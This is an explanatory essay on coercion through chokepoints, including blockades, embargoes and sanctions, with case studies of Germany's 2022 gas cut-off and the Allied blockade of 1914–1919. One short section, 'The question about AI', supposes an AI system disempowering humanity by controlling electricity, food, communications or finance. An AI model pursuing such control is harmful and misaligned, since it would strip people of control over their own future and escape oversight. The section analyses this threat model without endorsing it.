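# Blockades, Embargoes and Sanctions as Tests of Coercion Through Chokepoints

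## What coercion through a chokepoint is

Coercion through a chokepoint is the attempt to make others obey by cutting off, or threatening to cut off, something they cannot easily do without. A chokepoint, or bottleneck, is a route, resource or service that many depend on, that few control and that is hard to replace quickly, such as a strait that tankers pass through or a mineral that only one country refines. The party that cuts off the supply is the coercer, and the party whose behaviour it wants to change is the target. Governments have tried this for centuries, with warships, export bans and bank freezes. Each attempt tests whether control of a bottleneck makes those who depend on it obey.

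Brookings' *Chokepoints and coercion* (2026), an article on Iran and the freedom of the seas, warns that political relationships may replace norms of open transit in deciding who can use the main sea passages.

### Blockade, embargo, sanctions

A blockade uses armed force to stop traffic. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines it as an operation in which a belligerent (a party to a war) completely prevents movement by sea to or from an enemy port or coast. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) restates the legal rules in a text dating from 1994. Under these rules, the blockading side must declare the blockade, notify every belligerent and neutral state, treat the ships of all states alike and leave neutral ports open. The blockade must also be effective, meaning that it stops ships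 from getting through. It can meet this requirement for years while the target concedes nothing.

The same rules forbid a blockade if its sole purpose is to starve civilians, or if it would harm them excessively compared with the military advantage the blockading side expects. If civilians lack adequate food, the blockading side must let food in, though it may search the cargo. Some commentators doubt that the ban on starving civilians as a method of war covers naval encirclement at all, according to *Encirclement, Deprivation, and Humanity*, a study of these provisions.

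An embargo needs no warships, because the seller or its government refuses to trade. *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) recounts how the American Civil War combined an embargo with a blockade of the same cotton. The Confederacy tried to withhold its cotton, believing that a shortage would throw Northern workers out of their jobs and push Britain towards neutrality or better. Meanwhile, the Union navy was blockading Southern exports.

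Sanctions are a wider category that includes restrictions on trade, finance or travel. *International Economic Sanctions* uses the definition given by the economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues (2007), in which a government imposes a sanction when it deliberately cuts off, or threatens to cut off, its usual trade or financial dealings with a target for reasons of foreign policy. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) uses the Global Sanctions Database, which sorts 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 into trade, financial, travel, arms and military sanctions. About 80 per cent of the sanction regimes in force in 2023 did not directly target trade. This limits what sanctions can teach us about chokepoints, since a measure such as a travel ban on a minister does not cut off a country's supplies.

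The United Nations Charter distinguishes blockade from milder measures by whether armed force is used. Under Article 41, the Security Council may call on members to interrupt economic relations and rail, sea, air, postal or radio links without using armed force. If those measures prove inadequate, Article 42 allows military action, including blockade. Broadberry and Harrison draw a similar line between economic warfare, which is armed attack on an adversary's economy, and sanctions, which do damage in peacetime and by peaceful means.

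Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, classifies economic pressure by its purpose instead. He defines a sanction as an attempt to lower the target's overall economic welfare so that its government changes its political behaviour. If the coercer only wants better terms of trade, he calls it a trade war. In his terms, an American threat to punish China over human rights is a sanction, while one over copyright is a trade war. If the coercer wants to weaken an enemy's military capability, he calls it economic warfare, and he treats the strategic embargo, which withholds a few critical goods for the same purpose, as a special case. Purpose is harder to observe than the presence of warships, but one cannot judge whether a cut-off worked without knowing what the coercer wanted from it.

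### Coercion and brute force

Much of the vocabulary for describing purposes comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). In its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Taking is brute force, which pits strength against strength and works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, because it needs nobody's consent. Coercion works only on someone who has something to lose and can choose. The victim has to know what the coercer wants and believe that the harm depends on whether they comply.

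Brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration, a limit that matters a great deal for chokepoints. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a few good blows will disable a man, but making him walk to jail takes a hold that hurts until he does.

A cut-off that works by brute force results in denial, meaning that the target loses its ability to act, whether or not it agrees to anything. Coercion instead produces compliance, in which the target does all or a stated part of what the coercer demanded because of the pressure. Under Pape's test for whether sanctions caused the compliance, the target must have conceded a significant part of the demands, the coercer must have threatened or applied the sanctions before the target changed course, and no other explanation, such as imminent military defeat, may be more credible.

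Suppose a prince surrounds a walled town that guards a bridge and demands that the town council open the gates and swear allegiance. The council refuses all winter, until the guards are too weak from hunger to defend the walls and the prince's men climb in. The siege has not produced compliance, because the council never gave the order he demanded, but it has succeeded completely as denial. The prince has the bridge, which is enough if that was all he wanted. But if he wanted the town's gunsmiths to arm his next campaign, the siege has brought him no closer to that, and the gunsmiths may have died of hunger.

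Real cases are less clear-cut, partly because the same harm can coerce one person and only reduce another's strength. Schelling gives the example of the bombing of London in 1940. For Londoners, the bombs were pure pain and might have caused panic. For Churchill's government, they reduced efficiency because people came to work late or were too afraid to come at all, but a few casualties were not going to change its decisions. Hunger in a blockaded country is likewise unbearable for a family, while a ministry treats it as a loss of working days.

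Those who order blockades also often leave their purpose vague. Schelling thought it had never been quite clear whether the blockades of the American South, and of Germany and its allies in both world wars, were meant to make war unendurable for the people or to weaken the armies. People argued for both aims, and nobody had to choose between them as long as both were considered legitimate. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, military professionals dislike both the term "coercion", which has overtones of blackmail for them, and the term "brute force".

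### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is coercion that keeps a target from starting something. Compellence, Schelling's term, is coercion meant to make a target act or stop what it is already doing, and it is usually harder to achieve.

In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling explains the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road deters the next driver, who must then decide whether to crash. To make the parked car move by threatening a collision, the second driver has to approach so fast that he can no longer stop, which is harder to arrange.

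A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline. The deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. Compellent demands can also be less clear than deterrent ones. "Go back," unlike "stay where you are," leaves open how far. The coercer often has to begin the harm before the target takes the demand seriously, so it must be able to withstand the effects of its own action for as long as the pressure takes to work. It must also be able to stop, and the target must have grounds to believe that it will. Without these grounds, called assurance, even a target that would lose less by conceding than by holding out has little reason to concede.

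A blockade usually aims at compellence, but its ships work like a deterrent because they sit in the way and leave others to decide whether to run into them. When President Kennedy sent the fleet to sea around Cuba in October 1962, the Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to instruct its steamers whether or not to seek collision. Schelling compares the method to a landlord turning off a tenant's water and electricity instead of evicting him. Nobody gets hurt on the first day, and the coercer never faces a single moment when it must either cause the final collapse or back down. Schelling saw this as a way to avoid some of the dangers of compellence. The drawback is that slow harm gives the target time to adapt. Even if the navy turns back every ship, the target government may still concede nothing.

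### Four outcomes

"It worked" can mean at least four things when people talk about a cut-off, and each needs its own account:

- Economic damage: lost output, trade and income. For sanctions, Pape thinks the best single measure is the loss of national product over time.
- Death and suffering, which includes hunger and disease as well as deaths from violence.
- Policy change, meaning that the target complies with the demand. A change that it was going to make anyway does not count.
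- Loss of the ability to resist, which is what denial produces. Harrison, in *Key issues in economic warfare*, takes over a wartime formula of 1943 in which an enemy's economic fighting power, his capacity to keep his forces armed, fed and mobile, is the greatest element in his "power to resist".

A case can score high on one of these and zero on another because they happen to different people. A shortage hits firms and households. Hunger falls hardest on those with the least money and influence, while the decision to concede belongs to a cabinet whose members probably still have enough to eat. Biafra, for example, tried to secede from Nigeria in 1967. Pape attributes the starvation of two million people there to the blockade, but thinks it had little effect on the outcome. He also judges the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War a success as economic warfare and a failure as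 a sanction. Felbermayr and colleagues describe near agreement between disciplines, with economists now accepting that large economic costs do not always change what a government does.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a threat alone changes policy, leaving no damage or deaths to record. Schelling regarded such a threat as the most successful use of the power to hurt.

Not everyone separates these outcomes. David Baldwin, a political scientist, argued in *Economic Statecraft* (1985) that sanctions partly succeed if they harm a target that refuses to comply. This is a reasonable point, because governments also impose sanctions to punish, to impress third parties or to please their own voters. Pape replies that no sanction could ever fail by this standard, so no evidence could count against the claim that sanctions work. Pape's argument is stronger when the question is obedience, because a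 target that suffers harm but still refuses to comply has not obeyed.

### The question about AI

The same question comes up in discussions of advanced AI. In some takeover scenarios, an AI system, or many acting together, could disempower humanity by controlling only electric power, food, communications or finance. Disempowerment here means the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not humanity goes extinct. The claim can be that people would obey to get the supply back, which is a claim about compliance, or that people without the supply would soon be unable to stop anything the system did, which is a claim about denial. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. All of the historical evidence comes from coercion by human governments, which had human needs of their own.

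### The evidence

Theory in Schelling's manner predicts when a cut-off should compel, but it doesn't quantify how much a particular target will tolerate. Detailed case histories can trace demands and replies as they happened. However, Broadberry and Harrison found, over three centuries of examples, that so much else was changing at the same time that historians can seldom isolate the effect of the cut-off. They add that research on economic warfare has relied too heavily on Germany in two wars. Cases chosen because the target submitted can show that submission sometimes follows a cut-off, but not how often. Ongoing disputes are useful because they involve today's supplies and governments, though their outcomes are still unknown.

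Sanctions have numbered in the hundreds in every decade since the 1970s, which is enough for statistical study, but Broadberry and Harrison warn that coding the episodes numerically can hide how little they have in common. The counts can also be distorted by a selection effect if the cases that reach the stage of imposed sanctions differ systematically from those that don't. A target that is ready to give way may do so at the first threat, and a dataset of imposed sanctions would then contain too many stubborn targets.

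## Why cutting off supply might or might not compel

A target may concede at the first threat, after years of shortage, or never. Much depends on what it expects to get in return, and Schelling's point about assurance can be written as a short inequality.

Suppose that holding out will cost the target H. This counts only harm still to come, because conceding cannot undo what the target has already suffered. Doing what the coercer wants costs C, which might be the value of a province or of an ally. Let q be the probability that the harm stops once the target has conceded. If it doesn't stop, the target has paid C and suffers H as well. Conceding therefore costs C + (1 − q)H in expectation, while holding out costs H. The target does better by conceding only if C + (1 − q)H is less than H, which simplifies to:

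qH > C

Suppose the harm H is 100 and the loss from the concession C is 60. The target should concede only if q, the probability that conceding ends the harm, exceeds 0.6. If it puts q at 0.8, its expected loss from conceding is 60 + 20 = 80, less than the 100 it would lose by holding out, so it concedes. If it puts q at 0.5, the expected loss is 60 + 50 = 110, and it holds out, even though the harm is much greater than the loss from the concession itself. The coercer could lower the threshold to 0.3 by doubling the harm to 200. Halving its demand, so that C falls to 30, would have the same effect without hurting anyone further.

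If C is at least as large as H, no promise is good enough, because q cannot exceed 1 and so qH cannot exceed C. The coercer then has to threaten something worse or ask for less. A government that expects to be overthrown if it gives in may be in this position however bad the shortage gets.

When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, scholars disagreed about whether sanctions would force it to withdraw. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, economists tended to think sanctions would cost Iraq so much that Saddam Hussein would withdraw within a year. Many political scientists doubted it, because a leader who has used military force to get something probably puts a high value on keeping it. In effect, the economists were looking at H and the political scientists at C. The American-led coalition attacked after about five months, so nobody found out what a year of sanctions would have done.

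The inequality simplifies by treating a country as one person who both suffers the harm and makes the decision. If the cabinet feels only a tenth of the harm, an H of 100 for the population is an H of 10 for the people who decide, which is too low to exceed a C of 60. If pride makes conceding humiliating, the humiliation can be counted as part of C, but C may then rise with the pressure. A coercer that doubles the harm may therefore also make conceding worse for the target.

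A target can also misjudge H. Because it acts on its own estimate, a small harm that it greatly overestimates can compel it as effectively as a large one, at least until the harm arrives. The inequality also leaves out any demands that follow the concession. If giving up 60 leads to a second demand for another 60, the target stands to lose 120 in total, so it should refuse the first demand if H is 100.

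### Substitution

The economist Mancur Olson argued against estimating H from how much people use the blocked supply and how badly they need it. His book *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) is a history of Britain's food supplies in the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. By the twentieth century Britain depended heavily on imported food, and German submarines sank the ships that carried it, yet Britain did not starve. Olson's explanation was that no particular good is as essential as planners of blockades tend to assume. People need nourishment, but they can get it without imported wheat, and every large supply has some uses that people can give up with little harm. The British ploughed up pasture to grow crops, milled more of each grain into flour and kept fewer of the animals that ate grain.

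A hypothetical country has 100 units of grain. People eat 60, and farmers feed the other 40 to animals, which produce one unit of food for every five units of grain. This gives the country 60 + 8 = 68 units of food. When grain runs short, the country feeds people before animals.

| Grain lost | Grain left | Eaten directly | Fed to animals | Total food | Fall in food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 68 | – |
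| 30 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 62 | 9% |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 12% |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 56% |

Losing 30 per cent of the grain reduces the amount of food by only 9 per cent, but losing 70 per cent reduces it by 56 per cent. Each of the first 40 units of grain lost removes a fifth of a unit of food, and each unit after that removes a whole one. A steadily tightening blockade can therefore look harmless for a long time and then become deadly within a few months. For the same reason, a country that has coped well with a mild shortage has learned little about how it would cope with a severe one.

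The example assumes that farmers will sell their grain for bread instead of feeding it to pigs. If the government holds down the price of bread while pork sells for whatever buyers will pay, farmers will have good reason to keep feeding grain to pigs, and people will go hungry sooner than the table suggests. The example also leaves out new fields, smuggling and purchases from neighbours, all of which could help the target hold out longer. These take time, so the outcome often depends on whether the target's stocks last until its substitutes are ready.

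### Dependence and expected conflict

The coercer usually loses something too when it stops selling. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how such losses give one trading partner power over another. One of his main cases was Nazi Germany, which had drawn the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe into dependence on its market during the 1930s. He distinguished the supply effect of trade, in which a country obtains goods that make it stronger, from the influence effect, in which others come to fear losing the trade.

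The influence effect depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and on how long and painful it would be to find another trading partner. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and these goods make up a fiftieth of the neighbour's imports. If trade stops, the small country has to rebuild half its export business, while the large one has to find a few new suppliers. The large country can therefore keep the cut-off going for longer, which raises the H that the small country must expect. Hirschman also noticed that exporters who depend on the trade lobby their own government to stay on good terms with the buyer.

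Hirschman was mainly concerned with pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, examines networks such as those that carry payments and data. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where everyone else already is. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can therefore do great harm to a country with which it hardly trades. Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send each other payment instructions. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under European Union sanctions.

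Farrell and Newman add that the state also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it use the hub this way. Their argument explains where the power to impose a large H comes from. It has much less to do with C or q, so it cannot by itself predict whether the target will obey.

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, added expected future conflict to the calculation in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). A target that expects more conflict with the coercer has to consider how conceding now would affect later disputes. It may give up something it will need then, and it may get a reputation for giving in. For example, a target with H = 100, C = 60 and q = 0.9 concedes, because qH = 90, which is more than C. But if it expects conceding to weaken its position in later disputes by another 35, C rises to 95 and it refuses.

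Governments are keenest to sanction their adversaries, who are the least likely to concede, and reluctant to sanction their allies, who often would. Drezner also argued that many successes come from the threat of sanctions alone. Expected conflict probably lowers q as well, since an adversary's promise to stop is hard to believe. All of this applies whether the coercer is a government or an AI, except where that changes what the target believes about H and q.

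### The forecasts for German gas

Estimates of H usually come after the event, if at all, but economists published theirs before Germany lost its Russian gas in 2022. Germany had been buying about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia. The gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminals for liquefied natural gas, which travels by ship.

Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that a sudden end to Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by between 0.5 and 3 per cent in the short run. By comparison, German GDP fell by 4.5 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic. The estimate covered a stop ordered by either Russia or Germany, because many people were then urging Germany to impose an embargo.

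Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, went back over the forecast a year and a half later. Two of the three had helped to make it. They explain the reasoning with a very simple model, in which the whole economy combines gas with everything else, such as labour and machines. One number that matters is the share of gas in the economy's spending, which was about 1 per cent. The other is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace gas with other inputs. If σ is zero, the economy must use gas and other inputs in fixed proportions, and 20 per cent less gas means 20 per cent less output, however small the share of gas. If σ is 0.05, which is still very low, output as a fraction of its normal level is:

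(0.01 × g⁻¹⁹ + 0.99)^(−1/19)

Here g is the fraction of the gas that is left. With g = 0.8, output falls by 2.7 per cent instead of 20. The formula puts Olson's argument into algebra. As in the grain example, losses grow faster than the shortfall, and with only half the gas left, output falls by about 36 per cent. The loss also rises with gas's share of spending. If that share were 2 per cent instead of 1, a 20 per cent shortfall would cut output by 4.5 per cent.

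Industry leaders replied that their plants could not run without gas. Moll and colleagues think the industry leaders were often right about a particular furnace but wrong about the economy. A factory that uses ammonia can buy it from a country where gas is cheap. A glassmaker cannot convert a furnace to oil overnight, but it may be able to in a few months. The critics most feared a cascade, in which a gas shortage would reduce the supply of glass, then bottles, then medicine. The forecasters tested for this with a larger model of 40 countries and 30 sectors, which allowed shortages to spread down the supply chain but also allowed firms to import the missing goods. The largest loss they found was 2.3 per cent. They rounded it up to 3 because the model left out the job losses that falling consumer spending can cause.

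The economist James Hamilton, commenting on the retrospective paper, objected that the simple formula assumes that all workers and machines stay employed, which rules out a recession. The objection is fair, and Moll and colleagues themselves say the missing effects on demand are probably the biggest gap in the forecast.

Other forecasts were much gloomier. The German central bank forecast a loss of 5.1 per cent, a think tank financed by trade unions 6 per cent, and a study for a business association 12.7 per cent. The head of an industry-financed institute warned of two and a half to three million more unemployed, and the head of the chemicals company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. The economist Tom Krebs, in work that the trade union federation paid for, gave figures of up to 12 per cent. *The Energy Crisis in Germany* (Krebs 2023) describes these as the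 range of 5 to 12 per cent that the available simulations implied for a worst case. Chancellor Olaf Scholz sided with industry and said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

### What the cut-off cost

Russia had been holding back gas since the summer of 2021. In June 2022 it cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent, then to about 20 per cent, and at the end of August stopped it altogether. Explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later.

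According to Moll and colleagues, the Russian gas missing between July 2022 and March 2023 amounted to 41 per cent of Germany's normal consumption in those months. Extra gas from other countries, above all Norway, made up for 33 percentage points. Germans also used 20 per cent less gas than before, which left enough to put more into storage. Industry cut its use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent. Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13 per cent of the savings in 2022 to mild weather. Forecasters had expected power stations to save a great deal of gas, but the stations saved almost none, partly because French nuclear reactors were out of order and a drought had reduced hydropower.

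If σ had been zero in industry, industrial production should have fallen by about 26 per cent. Energy-intensive industries such as chemicals lost close to 20 per cent of their output, but production in other industries fell only slightly. BASF cut ammonia production at its main German site and supplied itself from its plants abroad, including one in the United States. GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, but it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

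The forecast's assumption about spending on gas can be checked more directly than its prediction for GDP. The forecasters estimated the loss with a rule of thumb, multiplying the fall in gas imports by the average share of gas in national spending before and after the shock. They assumed that this share would quadruple, from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent, which gave a loss of about 1 per cent for a 30 per cent fall in imports. The share did roughly quadruple, from about 1 to about 4 per cent. If gas had been the bottleneck that industry described, its price, and therefore its share of spending, should have risen much further.

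The German economy grew by 2 per cent, but it might have grown faster without the cut-off. Krebs compares actual output with what five German research institutes had forecast before the crisis. After one year, output was 4.3 per cent below the forecast and real wages were 3.4 per cent below. By the same method, the output loss was 2.5 per cent in the pandemic and 5.8 per cent in the financial crisis. In 2022 German workers suffered the largest fall in real wages since records began in 1950.

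Krebs's 4.3 per cent is above the upper end of the March 2022 forecast, but it includes everything the war did to the German economy, not just the loss of gas. It also depends on the institutes having been right to expect a strong year. Nobody has cleanly separated out the effect of the gas. Both sides' figures are consistent with a serious loss of income, and both are far short of economic collapse. In *What if?* (2024), the journal version of the forecast, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues kept their original verdict that the effects would be "substantial but manageable".

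The remaining disagreement is over timing. Krebs argues that government decisions and luck spared Germany the worst case, a physical shortage, so the gloomy forecasts were never tested. Many sceptics had similarly argued that Germany survived only because it kept filling its storage with Russian gas until August. Moll and colleagues reply that storage was about 65 per cent full at the end of the winter, and that Russian gas delivered since April came to about 40 per cent of capacity. Without that gas, and with everything else unchanged, storage would still have been 25 per cent full. This seems to answer the sceptics' claim that Germany would have run out, though an earlier stop would also have raised prices sooner, and Moll and colleagues concede that it would probably have cost more.

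Hamilton thinks the damage was modest mainly because Germany did not have to adjust alone. It had been passing gas on to its neighbours, and much of the adjustment came through lower exports. The European Union as a whole cut its gas use by 18 per cent. A target without such neighbours, or one whose neighbours had lost the same supply and had nowhere else to buy, would have faced a much larger H.

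### German policy on Ukraine

Before the cut-off, the German government kept buying Russian gas instead of sanctioning it, because it expected that losing the gas would be a catastrophe. Moll and colleagues add that the government was widely seen as taking a softer line on other sanctions and on support for Ukraine, partly for fear that Russia would retaliate. They leave it to historians to decide how far the warnings from industry delayed deliveries of advanced weapons. They had argued publicly that Germany could manage without Russian gas, so they are not neutral, but the decision to keep buying is a matter of record. In Schelling's terms this was deterrence, and it rested on an estimate of H that turned out to be much too high. Ministers had asked the companies that had bet most heavily on Russian gas for advice, much as Hirschman would have expected.

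European governments also wavered over a smaller demand. When President Putin decreed in March 2022 that buyers must pay in roubles, contrary to their contracts, the governments were reluctant to tell their companies clearly what to do. Poland and Bulgaria refused to pay in roubles, and Russia cut them off.

Germany did not abandon Ukraine after the gas stopped. In January 2023, during its first winter without Russian pipeline gas, it agreed to send Leopard 2 battle tanks. The inequality may explain why the cut-off achieved less than the fear of it. By then Germany was already bearing the harm and could see that it was bearable. It also had little reason to expect much in return for conceding, because Russia had withheld gas before the war and changed the terms of payment during it. Explosions in September 2022 had also destroyed the main pipeline and wrecked one of the two lines of Nord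 Stream 2, a newer pipeline alongside it that Moscow had offered to open.

In *Energy as Weapon*, Crescentini (2024) sees more political effect than this. He writes that the cut fragmented the coalition of European states helping Ukraine, but concludes that Russia did not achieve its political objective. A seller that delivers gas by pipeline can choose which buyers to cut off. Between 2021 and 2022, the European Union's imports of Russian gas fell from about 154 to 85 billion cubic metres, while Hungary's rose slightly, from 7.1 to 7.7 billion. These figures show that Russia rewarded a friendly government, but not that losing gas led any government to change its policy on Ukraine.

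## The blockade of Germany, 1914–1919

From August 1914 to July 1919, Britain and its allies tried to keep seaborne goods from reaching Germany, at first to help win the war and then, for eight months after the fighting stopped, to hold Germany to its surrender. Germany lost most of its imported food. German experts had forecast what the country could withstand, and the optimists expected substitutes to make up for lost imports. Optimists expected the same when Germany lost its Russian gas in 2022, but during the blockade hundreds of thousands of civilians died.

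### Stopping the ships

Navies used to blockade a port by stationing warships outside it. By 1913 mines, torpedoes, submarines and coastal guns had made this too dangerous, so the British Admiralty chose a "distant blockade", which closed the exits from the North Sea. One patrol watched the Channel from Dover, and another, which grew from 8 ships to 40, covered the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area. Because of the mines there, some of which were British, it advised merchant ships to keep to certain lanes, which led past British inspectors.

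*Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (Kramer, 2020) describes how the navy inspected shipping. Boarding parties sent suspicious ships to Kirkwall in Orkney, where customs officers telegraphed details of the cargo and its owners to London. A contraband committee there decided whether to release the ship, unload part of the cargo or send everything to a prize court, which ruled on captured property. The navy could not search every ship, so it relied on consuls, informants and clerks who copied shipping documents in neutral ports. Within a week of the outbreak of war, the Allies had captured 245 of Germany's roughly 1,500 merchant ships, and nearly all the others were stuck in neutral ports or the Baltic.

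At first the Allies seized weapons and other military goods, but took food and fuel only if they were meant for the armed forces. In the autumn of 1914 the British government expressly did not intend to starve German civilians. In February 1915 Germany declared the seas around Britain a war zone, and the Allies responded in March by banning all goods going to or coming from Germany. The ban did not meet the legal definition of a blockade, which required patrols outside enemy ports, so the Allied governments avoided the word in public, although Britain set up a Ministry of Blockade a year later.

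Germany could still buy from its neutral neighbours. Exports from New York to Germany fell from 90.7 to 5.8 million dollars in the first year of the war, while those to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose by almost the same amount, from 20 to 104 million. The Allies responded by rationing the neutrals, limiting their imports of essential goods to pre-war quantities. This didn't stop Dutch farmers from selling their own produce to Germany while Dutch consumers ate imported food. In the first half of 1916, Germany received five million gold marks' worth of food from the Netherlands every day. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a secret meeting of politicians that without the neutrals Germany would have lost the war early that year.

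The Allies closed these gaps slowly. They bought up neutral produce at above-market prices. Neutral steamers needed coal, much of it British, and Britain supplied it only to ships that accepted its rules. British firms, which insured much of the world's shipping, could not do business with companies the government had blacklisted. This took negotiation, because too much pressure might have driven Sweden or the Netherlands to Germany's side. After the United States entered the war in 1917, it imposed an almost total embargo on the Netherlands, and Dutch food exports to Germany dwindled to nothing in 1918. By then Germany was importing about a fifth of its pre-war volume of goods.

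Most British planners had expected the blockade to work slowly. A naval memorandum of 1905 predicted that Germany would suffer considerable losses, but only over time. In *Planning Armageddon* (2012), the historian Nicholas Lambert argued instead that Britain had planned a fast economic attack, comparable in purpose to the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's scheme for defeating France within weeks. In Lambert's account, Britain would use its hold on shipping, credit, insurance and telegraph cables to throw the German economy into panic, but the government soon retreated because the plan was also hurting British and American business. Kramer finds little evidence for this and accuses Lambert of ignoring most of the documents. Even if Lambert is right, his evidence concerns counter-leverage, the harm that comes back to the coercer, and doesn't establish what a sudden financial cut-off would have made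 Germany do.

### Germany's substitutes

Estimates of how much of its food Germany imported before the war range from a tenth to a third. Kramer trusts the experts of the Eltzbacher commission, who concluded in December 1914 that imports supplied 20 per cent of the calories. The share was higher for fats, at 42 per cent. Germany also imported about 6 million tons of animal feed a year and bought all its saltpetre, a source of nitrogen for both fertilizer and explosives, from Chile.

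The commission thought that Germany could adapt its diet and "withstand a war lasting for many years". Max Rubner, a leading nutritionist, said in the same month that eating less meat and fat would make up for nearly all the missing food. Olson made the same argument about substitution half a century later.

Germany managed to make most of the nitrogen it needed. Fritz Haber had recently found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, and BASF had turned it into an industrial process. In July 1914 BASF's annual output was equivalent to 6,000 tons of nitrogen. With a state guarantee of high profits, the company raised this to 200,000 tons a year. By the end of 1915 this and another new process were meeting 90 per cent of the demand for explosives and 70 per cent of the demand from farms. Kramer calls this a success, though farms were still short of nitrogen.

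Germany's efforts to manage its food supply went badly. Bakers stretched bread with potatoes and mills ground almost the whole grain into flour, but saving animal feed was harder. In the spring of 1915 the authorities had millions of pigs slaughtered so that people could eat what the pigs would have eaten. The slaughter also reduced the supply of fat and manure. The government capped food prices, and farmers responded by holding back their produce, selling it illegally or feeding it to their animals.

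In 1916 bad weather and disease cut the potato harvest to about half that of the previous year. The following winter, which Germans remember as the turnip winter, city dwellers lived largely on swedes, a crop normally grown for livestock. Rubner, who had been so hopeful two years earlier, looked back on that winter in a report of November 1918, which Rubmann (1919) reprinted in *Hunger!*. Rations that winter covered barely half of an average person's peacetime needs, and in the summer of 1917 they at times covered only a third. In Leipzig, people had reportedly lost 20 to 25 per cent of their body weight.

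People with money supplemented their rations on the black market, where butter cost 24 marks a pound by the end of the war. Rubmann's collection also describes a widow with three children at school who earned 45 marks a week in a factory.

### Who or what caused the hunger

German writers at the time blamed the blockade for almost everything, and many historians have followed them. Kramer thinks they are largely wrong. Two-thirds of the men who worked in agriculture joined the army, which also took the horses. In Westphalia, the area planted with potatoes fell by 31 per cent and the area under wheat by 32 per cent. Broadberry and Harrison had argued that enough food remained for everyone, but that farmers preferred eating it to selling it at a low price. Kramer agrees in part, but adds that production also fell. His best comparison is with Russia, which had been a major exporter of food before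 the war and so should have had plenty once the exports stopped. Yet by 1916 its cities were also short of food, because of conscription, collapsing railways and failed rationing.

Kramer also separates the effects of the blockade from those of being at war with Germany's suppliers. Even without a blockade, Russia would not have sold grain to an enemy, and the British Empire, which had supplied almost half of Germany's imported oilseeds, would not have sold those either. Germany also had trouble paying for what it could still buy, since more than half of its exports had gone to countries that it was fighting by 1917. Kramer concludes that the blockade and the wider Allied economic warfare caused at most half of the external loss, and that internal causes probably mattered more than external ones. Taken literally, this means that the Allied measures caused less than a quarter of the total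 loss. He does not show how he arrived at these proportions.

His own figures for wheat suggest that the blockade's share was larger. Of the 2.5 million tons that Germany imported in 1913, about 40 per cent came from the United States, which was neutral until April 1917 and had good reason to keep selling. Russia and Canada, both enemies once war began, together supplied a third. At least until 1917, the blockade probably reduced Germany's wheat imports more than the loss of enemy suppliers did.

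Dividing the blame into shares is also misleading, because shortages compound. In the earlier example of a country with 100 units of grain, losing 30 units reduced its food by only 9 per cent. If a blockade takes 30 units and a bad harvest takes another 30, the country loses 41 per cent of its food. Most of that loss occurs only because the two shortages coincide. In peacetime Germany could have bought food abroad to make up for the poor harvest of 1916. With a normal harvest, its farmers at work and better distribution, it might have got through the blockade, as Rubner had expected.

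### Counting the dead

The German health authorities announced the best-known figure, 763,000 deaths, to a meeting of doctors in Berlin in December 1918. According to the newspaper article in Rubmann's collection, they compared civilian deaths in each year of the war with those in 1913. Deaths were 9.5 per cent higher in 1915, 14 per cent in 1916, 32 per cent in 1917 and 37 per cent in 1918. The authorities left out deaths from influenza and attributed all the other excess deaths to the blockade.

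German civilians clearly suffered badly during the war. In towns with at least 15,000 inhabitants, tuberculosis killed more people in the first half of 1918 than in all of 1913. When asked in 1917 about the health of its residents, one home for the chronically ill replied that they had all died. The rise in deaths does not by itself show that the blockade caused it. Civilian mortality also rose in Britain and France, where food was less scarce, and German civilians lacked coal as well as food. The German authorities were also preparing a case against the blockade, which was still in force, so they had a reason to attribute deaths to it.

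A 1928 German study sponsored by the Carnegie Endowment estimated 424,000 deaths. It too counted deaths above the pre-war level, but left out infants under one and Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had lost. It attributed these deaths mainly to shortages of food and fuel, and listed influenza separately. Differences in who was counted explain some of the gap between the two figures.

Kramer gives a range of 478,500 to 800,000 deaths from diseases related to hunger and malnutrition. He took the lower number from a footnote by the historian Jay Winter and the higher one from an encyclopedia article on famine. Two other historians also give 800,000, but they relied on German sources from just after the war, and one of them admits that the number may be too high. The 800,000 figure is therefore probably not independent of the 763,000 figure. Kramer leaves open how many of the deaths the blockade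 caused.

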